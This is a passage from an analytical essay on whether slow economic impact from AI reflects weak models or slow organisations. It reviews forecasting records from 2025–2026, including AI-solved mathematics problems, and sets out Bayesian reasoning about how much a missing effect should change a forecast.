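Patel also argues that if models could do the work of knowledge workers, who earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, customers would gladly spend trillions on them. He estimates that the AI companies' revenue falls short by a factor of 10,000.

That figure is about ten times too large. World output is a little over $110 trillion a year, and about half of it goes to workers. If knowledge workers receive half of that, they earn somewhat under $30 trillion, and a ten-thousandth of that is about $3 billion. But by the end of 2025 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, and Anthropic's at nearly half that. The gap was therefore about 1,000-fold, and AI revenue has grown fast since.

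Revenue is also hard to compare with wages, because it depends on the price of the work as well as the amount. Suppose models did a tenth of all knowledge work, worth $3 trillion at human wages, and competition pushed the price down to a hundredth of those wages. The AI companies would earn $30 billion, about what they earned in late 2025. They would earn the same if models did a thousandth of all knowledge work at full human wages.

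Working time is a better measure. American workers estimate that AI saves them 2.2 percent of their hours, or about one hour in 45, so the gap between the hours saved and all hours worked is less than two orders of magnitude.

Patel could reply that an AI that could do any office job at a hundredth of the price would save far more than one hour in 45. That is true if firms adopt useful technology quickly, which is the point in dispute. Revenue and hours saved both depend on the models' ability and on firms' willingness to use them, so we can't tell from either which is lacking.

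The same difficulty affects his defence of raising his standard for artificial general intelligence. If he had seen Gemini 3, Google's leading model of late 2025, in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It didn't, so he concluded that his old standard had left something out. He now reserves the term for AI that could, for example, completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs.

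Revising a definition after a failed prediction is reasonable, but Patel infers the models' shortcomings from their low revenue. If slow firms caused the low revenue, his old definition may have been fine. He expects to make similar revisions in future, because he thinks that by 2030 the models will earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year and still be missing something. That forecast is at least testable, since it gives a date and an amount.

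### The case that organisations are too slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case that adoption is slow because organisations are slow in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because an advance in AI must pass through several stages before it affects output, and each stage has its own speed limit. The table follows slides from a talk by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*.

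| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Test scores | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Models that can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, worries about safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to firms, laws and norms |

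Faster invention doesn't remove the later limits on adoption. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call it strange that some readers had come round to their view because GPT-5, then OpenAI's new model, disappointed them. Their forecast of slow effects assumes that models may keep improving quickly, so neither a poor model nor a breakthrough is a reason to change one's mind about it. In their view, AI's small impact so far is weak evidence about how good the models are.

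Some evidence suggests that people leave useful AI abilities unused. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of free ChatGPT users and 7 percent of subscribers chose one on a given day, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Users could have switched by picking a different model from a menu, without any company having to reorganise. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began switching to thinking automatically, so the obstacle did not last decades.

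Their other examples are harder to attribute to organisations or models alone. The medical-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In practice it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to detect sepsis that doctors had already diagnosed. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals adopt AI slowly, but the model also couldn't do the job.

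They also point out that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers can't train a model on it in advance. They count this as a limit on how fast anyone can build useful applications. Patel would count it as a missing ability, because a new employee faces the same unwritten knowledge and picks it up in a few months. On this point, the two sides differ mainly in what they call the same fact.

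Reporting from late 2026 contains many complaints about organisations. Peck (2026), in *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI*, describes a dinner for personnel executives, one of whom had inherited a $10 million AI bill and no clear account of what the money had achieved. Brian Elliott, who works with the consulting firm Charter, told her that almost every company has employees who report gains while the company itself sees no results. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic names "natural resistance to change" within organisations as an obstacle to its growth.

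These sources have an interest in blaming organisations. Consultants sell reorganisation, and a company that makes models would rather blame its customers' habits than its product. Some of the resistance also comes from doubts about the models. Banks told to let AI agents act for their customers worry that they will have to pay for purchases the customers never wanted, and they would worry less if the agents were reliable enough not to make them.

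### Who should be ahead?

If organisations are the obstacle, those with little to reorganise, such as the self-employed, new firms and the AI companies themselves, should be far ahead of everyone else in adopting AI. If the models are the obstacle, adoption should be slow in these groups too, and should speed up when a better model arrives.

The Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom finds that small firms and the self-employed are adopting AI clearly faster than large firms, according to *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. This fits the explanation that adoption is slow because organisations are slow, but American survey data show that larger firms are more likely to use AI.

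The way surveys count firms may explain some of the conflict. Suppose every worker has a 5 percent chance of using AI, whatever the size of the firm, and a firm counts as an adopter if at least one worker uses it. Then 5 percent of one-person businesses would be adopters, compared with more than 99 percent of firms with 100 workers. Firm-level adoption rates can therefore make large organisations look further ahead even when their employees are no more likely to use AI than anyone else.

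If slow organisations are the obstacle, firms that adopt AI quickly should also be getting results from it. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum told Gao that the technology is mature enough for many uses, and that small start-ups make the necessary changes easily and benefit most from AI. If so, they should be taking customers from older firms. The article has no figures on whether they are, or on how much faster the small firms Bloom describes are adopting AI.

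The two explanations are easier to tell apart in software, because programmers can try a new tool on their own and quickly check whether its code runs. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that in October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, dismissed AI agents as slop and expected them to need another decade. Two months later he tried some newer ones and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The tools had improved in those two months, which was too little time for software companies to have reorganised much.

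Karpathy is only one person, and unusually skilled, but Peck also has little doubt that AI has changed how software engineers work. Organisation has since become more of a problem. Elliott told her that companies now write code faster but are no quicker at deciding what to do with it.

### Inside the AI companies

OpenAI's staff have strong reasons to use AI, and their employer makes it easy. Yet until August 2025, Codex, the company's agent for longer tasks, produced less than 10 percent of the text that AI generated for the average employee. By June 2026 it produced over 85 percent, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Engineers had mostly switched to Codex by December 2025. Lawyers, recruiters and finance staff followed around April 2026, and switched much faster.

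Organisational barriers at OpenAI were low throughout, so the most likely reason for the change is that Codex improved, which supports Patel. But the figures show only that staff moved from a chatbot to an agent, and a recruiter who uses an agent all day may not fill any more vacancies.

A comparison between companies suggests instead that organisations are slow. Plugins connect OpenAI's agents to a firm's data and give them instructions for particular jobs. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that 9 percent of weekly users at typical firms use plugins, against 21 percent at the leading firms and 95 percent inside OpenAI. They all have access to the same product, so its quality alone can't explain a tenfold difference. Some of the difference must come from the kind of work, since OpenAI is a software company using its own invention, but a good deal probably comes from how firms are organised.

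Slow adoption is harder to blame on the organisation at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, because few organisations have better access to AI or know more about it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI is automating some parts of it. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the report says that AI writes over 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

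About six weeks later, in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Both statements can be true, because AI could be doing much of the work without speeding it up if each advance is harder to find than the last. DeepMind's methods are also changing quickly. The share of its code changes made largely by AI rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September.

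Both statements come from interested parties. The head of a laboratory has reason to advertise rapid progress, while in a safety report acceleration counts as a risk, so it is convenient to find none. The report deserves more weight because it includes figures, but it may already be out of date.

Even a laboratory with excellent models and perfect organisation might not speed up, because experiments need chips, which are scarce. DeepMind's result therefore only partly measures what its models can do.

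Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested ability more directly. They asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. Their best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement. Slow organisations can't explain the shortfall, because the agents didn't have to work around managers or regulators. The test covered only one method, so the percentage is a rough guide.

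OpenAI's *The work now within reach* describes a similar division of labour. In August 2026 the company's research staff used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, but people still set the priorities and judged the results.

### What happens when the models improve

The two obstacles affect each other. Suppose an insurer's claims department costs $2 million a year, and redesigning it around AI would cost $1 million. A model that can handle a fifth of the claims saves $400,000 a year. If checking its work costs $300,000, the redesign takes ten years to pay for itself, and a sensible manager will wait. An outsider would think the organisation was slow to adopt a powerful tool. If a better model handles half the claims and needs only $200,000 of checking a year, the redesign pays for itself in 15 months.

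Slow adoption can in turn slow the models' improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor note that developers of self-driving cars needed real driving to improve the technology but, for safety, could expand that driving only gradually, so the process took over two decades. If AI has to learn unwritten knowledge inside firms, it can't do so until the firms give it access.

Still, it matters a great deal which obstacle is larger. Suppose the share of work done with AI equals the share the models could do, multiplied by the share of firms organised to use them. Then two very different situations could explain why about 6 percent of American working hours involved AI in mid-2026.

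| | Work the models could do | Firms ready to use them | Work done with AI now | If the models could do 90% | If every firm were ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations are the main obstacle | 60% | 10% | 6% | 9% | 60% |
| Models are the main obstacle | 10% | 60% | 6% | 54% | 10% |

The last two columns each change one thing and leave the other as it is now. If organisations are the main obstacle, a huge advance in the models raises AI use only from 6 to 9 percent, and forecasters should pay more attention to how firms are changing than to test scores. If the models are the main obstacle, the same advance raises AI use to 54 percent, and forecasters could hardly foresee that rise from today's low figure.

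So Patel has more reason than Narayanan and Kapoor to expect rapid change later, even though they allow for fast technical progress and he thinks less of today's models than many AI optimists do. But he expects AI companies to solve on-the-job learning gradually, and thinks they may need another five to ten years to build models that learn on the job as well as people do.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It is right that a slow start does not show continuity, because both rows of the table predict a slow start. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

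Slow firms can also lose their customers to faster ones. If new firms built around AI had 1 percent of an industry's sales and doubled their share every year, they would have 64 percent after six years, even if no established firm changed. That could happen in advertising or software, where anyone can set up a business. It is much less likely in banking or medicine, where a newcomer needs a licence and the law may require a person to make the decisions.

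## What does the forecasting record of 2025 and 2026 show?

People who made numerical forecasts about AI in 2025 mostly underestimated what the models would be able to do and how much customers would pay for them. They correctly expected GDP and employment to change little.

Many of these numbers come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), published in October, he compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what had happened.

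| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **What models can do** | | |
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software task that models complete 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| **Commercial use** | | |
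| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| **The whole economy** | | |
| Large effect on GDP or employment by now | No (most forecasters) | No |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd was more optimistic about it than most, but models passed the score he had forecast for the end of 2026 a year early. Experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave even odds that models would reach 55 percent by 2027 and 75 percent by 2030.

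Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points. On a test where scores keep doubling, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, but looks like almost nothing.

The forecast for AI's share of work was also too low, but for a different reason. The 5.7 percent figure dates from the middle of 2025, so panel members who forecast 4 percent for the end of that year probably underestimated how much people already used AI. The share then grew by only about 10 percent in a year, and it would have to grow by more than 25 percent a year to reach the 18 percent that the median expert expects by 2030. At the recent pace, it also won't reach the 12 percent that Todd forecast for 2027, though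 he thinks it still could.

Revenue beat some aggressive forecasts. In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, the largest AI company's annual revenue reaches $38 billion by September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion, although events overall have moved only 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. Revenue can grow this quickly without noticeably changing GDP because it started so small. Even if American customers had paid all of the $100 billion, it would be only a third of 1 percent of the American economy.

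### The optimists underestimated revenue too

Epoch AI reviewed a separate AI Digest survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. These forecasters were unusually bullish, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

The forecasters did well on tests of the models. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They were a little too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software (they forecast 88 percent and the result was 81), and too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems (62 percent and 82). But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the three companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct one would have produced a forecast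 of only $19 billion.

The forecasters overestimated public concern the most. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. Some who gave the highest forecasts had expected AI's effects on jobs to alarm people. These forecasters were right about the technology but wrong about how soon society would feel its effects. The argument from missing impact helps to avoid this mistake.

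People who expected such machines by 2030 made forecasts about as accurate as those of people who expected them later. One year's test scores were therefore little evidence of which group is right about the long run.

### The sudden change in mathematics

Until 2026 AI had not solved any of the great open problems in mathematics, and few people expected it to do so soon. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a December 2024 survey answered by AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them.

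The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected faster progress. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts about science between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040, which is about 6 percent a year if the chance is the same every year. AI solved one, or helped substantially, within twelve months.

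The doubters had sensible reasons. Language models produce likely text, and one wrong step ruins a proof. *The Shape of Math To Come*, written in October 2025, calls the evidence for continued rapid progress compelling but doubts that greater reliability over long chains of reasoning would be enough. Others thought the models lacked originality. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville believed they were not very good at producing insights near the limits of human knowledge, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he wrote that this was "clearly no longer the case". Todd expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new, and gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a major problem by December 2027.

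Some critics were much more certain. In September 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day prove the Riemann hypothesis (Häggström 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of progress that followed, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

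In May 2026 an AI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. One mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that they would have recommended the disproof to one of the field's best journals without hesitation, and that no earlier AI proof came close. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI also rose, from 4 percent in April to 25 percent in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

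On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that a solution can "blow up", or develop a singularity, and the program Lean checked the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the agents worked for 88 hours and that the computing and electricity cost an estimated $10 million or more.

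Four weeks later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. One result came close to the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Tim Santens said in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought of it as "complete science fiction".

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean code and has passed several independent checks, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Days earlier, the forecasting site Metaculus's central estimate for the date of a proof was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*,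 cautions that many users there rarely update their numbers, so they probably expected a proof somewhat sooner. About a month before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

### Why there was so little warning

While models improved from completing half of a proof to completing nine-tenths of it, they had still solved no famous problems. Their progress was visible on other measures. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems came within a point of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and by the end of that year models had solved 40 percent of the FrontierMath benchmark.

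Test scores were a better guide than the absence of famous proofs, but people who watched the scores were surprised too. In February 2026, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 13 percent chance that models would score above 80 percent on the hardest part of FrontierMath by the end of the year. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that the score was about 90 percent by autumn.

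Results from FrontierMath count against the idea that AI has solved only minor problems, though the ones it solved may still have been easier than everyone had thought. FrontierMath includes 49 open problems that mathematicians graded by importance beforehand. By autumn, AI had solved five alone and five more with human help, and 39 were still unsolved. Success did not depend much on the grade. AI had a part in solving 6 of the 22 least important problems, 2 of the 18 in the next grade, and 2 of the 9 in the top two grades. The Riemann hypothesis is even harder to dismiss as an easy problem, because people had named it for decades as a test that only very advanced AI would pass.

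The computer-checked proofs also suggest why mathematics changed before most other work. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, but no one needs to read them to know that the theorem is true, because Lean can check every line. This largely removed Frey's bottleneck, the expert who has to verify the output. Lawyers and accountants have no such program to check most of their work.

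This limits what we can infer about the economy from the mathematics. It also makes the proofs more worrying to Häggström, a mathematical statistician who thinks mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research. He expects AI to be able to start improving itself within months. The comparison is reasonable because programmers can test many ideas for better AI automatically, but experiments with large models, unlike proofs, need scarce chips.

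People can also overcorrect after a surprise like this. Mowshowitz reports that one prediction market had given a 5 percent chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. Within a week of the Riemann proof, the odds were above 50 percent. He called the jump an overreaction.

### The same pattern before ChatGPT

Forecasters had already underestimated AI's test scores when AI was much less famous. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and experts on AI, biology or nuclear weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

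Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given a 9.3 percent chance to the score that models achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems, while experts had given it 21.4 percent. For the score on MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge, the figures were 7.2 and 25 percent. Superforecasters have an excellent record on elections and wars, where little usually changes from one year to the next, but that experience may not prepare them well to forecast a technology that improves this quickly.

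Open Philanthropy found a similar split in forecasts it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Forecasters had underestimated progress on tests and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference. The economic questions were about things like the stock market value of technology companies, which is very different from GDP.

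### Forecasts that ran too high

Optimists did much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By August 2026 the site had settled five predictions, and only one had come true, that an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four that failed were Hinton's remark about radiologists, Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Amodei's that AI would soon write 90 percent of code.

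A list of prominent predictions will contain many extreme ones, so it can't show how optimists in general performed. Some of the failed predictions were also too early rather than absurd. AI was largely responsible for 91 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind by September 2026, about a year after the date Amodei predicted, although DeepMind is not a typical employer. Todd suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months.

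The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review that grades its own predictions, has also found that its misses are mostly about timing. Of 69 predictions since 2018, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model in the following year, but this happened later. Its worst recent miss was a sceptical prediction that investment in humanoid robots would fade.

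Todd's scoring has weaknesses too. He chose many of the questions, graded himself and covered only 18 months. He also graded forecasts for the end of 2026 two months early. An early count finds more forecasts that were too low, because a forecast for December can be proved too low in April but can't be proved too high until December has passed. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may still prove too high.

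The surprises about FrontierMath, the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis also overlap. All three depended on how quickly models improved at mathematics, so they are closer to one large error than to three. The low forecasts of programming ability and revenue are more independent evidence that people underestimated AI.

### Why the quiet economy was easier to predict

Predicting that AI would have no large effect on GDP by 2026 took little insight. Growth rarely changes much from one year to the next, and an AI effect of half a percentage point would have been too small to see in the data. Todd, who thought human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, still wrote that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while". Optimists and sceptics both made this forecast, so its success doesn't support one side over the other.

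Still, anyone who expected another ordinary year because the 2025 statistics were flat was right about productivity, which grew about as fast in the third quarter of 2026 as it had in 2025. Over the same period, the best FrontierMath score rose from 40 to 94 percent, and AI, which had not solved any Millennium problem before, proved the Riemann hypothesis. These advances did not show up in national statistics. When someone finds a proof, it adds nothing to GDP beyond the cost of the computing.

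Forecasters have long treated AI's abilities and economic growth as separate questions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave even odds that by 2060 an AI would exist that could pass several demanding tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify it as an AI. Yet they gave only a 2.75 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100, while the experts gave 19 percent, as Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* These growth forecasts extend more than seventy years into the future, so two years without such growth provide little evidence about their accuracy.

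Economists in the survey that Money and Banking described also saw only a loose connection, expecting much the same unemployment in 2030 whether AI progressed slowly or rapidly. Other people link AI progress and unemployment more closely. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with employees of Anthropic, which published the study. More than half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, against 5 percent of American workers. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

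If ordinary workers are right about that link but have underestimated the models, as most forecasters did in 2025, they expect too little unemployment. If the economists are right, even a large error about the models would barely change the 2030 unemployment rate.

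## How should a forecast change when an expected effect has not appeared?

A missing effect counts against a forecast only to the extent that the forecast made that effect likely by now. The lack of an AI boom so far should greatly lower confidence in a prediction of one by 2026 but barely change confidence in a prediction of one for 2040.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities. In its simplest form it compares two hypotheses:

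odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose you think a colleague is equally likely to be in her office or at home, so the odds are 1 to 1. You knock, and nobody answers. When she is in, she answers nine knocks out of ten, so the probability of silence is 0.1 if she is in and 1 if she is at home. The likelihood ratio is 0.1, and the chance that she is in falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. If instead she usually wears headphones and answers only two knocks out of ten, the ratio is 0.8, and the chance falls only to 44 percent.

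Failing to see an expected effect is always some evidence that the effect is absent, unless the measure could never have shown it. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong as a general rule. But the evidence may be very weak. For example, only a large AI effect would stand out in national productivity figures, so not seeing one there is weak evidence that AI has had no effect.

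Some philosophers take the stricter view that absence counts as evidence only when people strongly expected to find something. Brewer objects in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that this doesn't fit the study of the distant past, where researchers seldom expect to find evidence but still draw conclusions when they find none. The odds form avoids this problem because it treats absence as weak evidence when the expectation was weak. Brewer proposes that missing evidence is useful because it gives researchers a framework for investigating related assumptions. For AI, these include assumptions about how much people use it, whether the time they save becomes output, and how long firms take to reorganise.

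### A worked example

Suppose there are three views of AI's economic effect. On the weak view, it stays small. On the slow view, it becomes large, but only after decades. On the fast view, it becomes large within several years. The observation is that no clear effect on the whole economy has appeared by the end of 2026. The probabilities below are illustrative, and readers can replace them with their own.

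| | Weak | Slow but large | Fast and large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the observation | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Probability of no clear effect by the end of 2026 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Product of the two | 0.285 | 0.360 | 0.180 |
| Probability after the observation | 35% | 44% | 22% |

The products add up to 0.825, and dividing each by that total gives the last row. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.)

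The 0.60 for the fast view could come from a 50 percent chance that AI's effect would be large by now and an 80 percent chance that the statistics would show a large effect. Together these give a 40 percent chance of seeing one and a 60 percent chance of not seeing one. If the statistics would show a large effect only half the time, the 0.60 becomes 0.75, and the fast view ends with a probability of 26 percent instead of 22.

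In the example, the missing effect lowers the probability of the fast view by about a quarter. The drop would be much larger if supporters of the fast view had confidently predicted a visible effect by now. If they had put the chance of seeing no effect by the end of 2026 at only 10 percent, the probability of the fast view would fall from 30 percent to about 4 percent.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. Someone who began with 80 percent on the fast view and 10 percent on each of the others would still give the fast view 72 percent after the first calculation. They can agree with a doubter about what the missing effect shows and still expect a different future.

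The calculation also means that optimists who would have counted a clear effect as evidence for their view must count its absence as evidence against it. In the table, a clear effect by the end of 2026 had a probability of 0.05 on the weak view and 0.40 on the fast view. Seeing one would have raised the probability of the fast view to 69 percent. Not seeing one lowers that probability, but by a smaller amount, because a clear effect was the less likely outcome.

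Other observations can shift the forecast in the opposite direction. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion by the middle of 2026. Suppose the probability of this was 0.1 on the weak view, 0.3 on the slow view and 0.5 on the fast view. The next table combines this evidence with the missing effect.

| What we observe | Weak | Slow but large | Fast and large |
|---|---|---|---|
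| Nothing yet | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| No clear effect | 35% | 44% | 22% |
| No clear effect, after the fast view's supporters had predicted one | 42% | 53% | 4% |
| No clear effect, but revenue above $100 billion | 13% | 48% | 40% |

With revenue included, the fast view ends more probable than it began, and the weak view loses more than half its probability. But the revenue figures are the most doubtful inputs in the example, because we already know the outcome and can easily persuade ourselves that one view predicted it. Someone who thinks many customers are still experimenting might choose 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 instead. The fast view would then end at 30 percent, where it started.

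### How much do quiet years count?

Another approach treats a large effect as an event that could happen in any year, and asks how far each quiet year should lower the chance for the next. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, gives a rule for this. He was forecasting artificial general intelligence, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost, but the same arithmetic works for an economic effect. If the chance in the first year was p, then after n years without the event,

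chance in the next year = 1 / (n + 1/p)

Giving an event a 10 percent chance in the first year is like imagining ten earlier years in which it happened once. After four real years without it, the record is one in fourteen, so the chance for the next year is about 7 percent.

| First-year chance | Chance for the fifth year, after four quiet ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 7.1% |
| 1% | 0.96% |

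Four years without the expected event should change a bold forecast a lot, but a cautious one very little. Someone who started at 1 percent a year expected a long wait, so the event's absence is no surprise. Even someone who started at 10 percent a year should not conclude that the event is remote, since the chance that it happens within the next ten years falls only from 53 percent to 43 percent.

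Davidson's formula also lets the forecaster set how firmly to hold the starting estimate. The version above uses his preferred value. If the forecaster holds the estimate half as firmly, four years without the effect lower it from 10 percent to 5.6 percent, instead of to 7.1 percent.

The 50 percent row is the traditional version, which the mathematician Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Davidson rejects it for AI because it implies that researchers had a 91 percent chance of succeeding in their first ten years. He thinks a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is more reasonable, and uses 1 in 300 as his central figure.

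If the chance of building general AI in the first year of research was 1 in 300, decades of failure should lower the forecast only slightly. The chance of success within the next 16 years would have been 5.1 percent when research began in 1956, and 4.2 percent in 2020, after 64 years of failure. Davidson concludes that the failure to build general AI by 2020 was not strong evidence against building it by 2036. Anyone who puts the chance much lower must have expected from the start that it would take centuries.

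Four years without the event rule out only high yearly chances of it. If the chance is q every year, the probability of four years in a row without the event is (1 − q)⁴, which equals 5 percent when q is 53 percent. So at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the yearly chance could still be as high as 53 percent. That is an upper limit, not an estimate. Ten years without the event would lower the limit to 26 percent, and thirty to about 10 percent.

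### When the chance changes

Both calculations assume that the event is equally likely every year, though the forecaster may not know how likely. That is a poor assumption for a technology that keeps improving. Suppose the chance is 1 percent in the first year and doubles each year. The probability that the event doesn't happen in the first four years is then 86 percent. But the chances in the next three years are 16, 32 and 64 percent, which gives the event a 79 percent chance of happening during that period.

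If the chance instead stayed at 1 percent, the probability of four quiet years would be 96 percent. The likelihood ratio between the two cases is about 0.9, so the quiet years barely help to tell them apart, even though the event is probable within three years in one case and very unlikely in the other.

Davidson admits that a constant chance each year is unrealistic, so he also tries counting growth in research effort or computing power instead of calendar years. Both were growing quickly, so he expected unusually many new attempts in the years before 2036. With his central inputs, the estimate for 2036 is 4 percent when he counts years, 8 percent with researchers' work, and 15 percent with computing.

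One commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer from Epoch AI, rejects the whole approach, arguing that research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success could tell us anything about later ones. This is a serious problem for economic effects, which build up gradually and have no obvious starting year. Davidson also leaves out evidence of how close today's systems are to the goal, which many people consider the most important evidence. His rule is best used to check whether someone is reading too much into a few years without the expected effect.

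A forecaster who expects the effect by a certain date or not at all should revise differently. For example, a forecaster might give a 20 percent chance that AI will never have a large visible effect and spread the other 80 percent evenly over the ten years from 2025 to 2034.

| Quiet years so far | Chance that the effect never comes | Chance for the next year |
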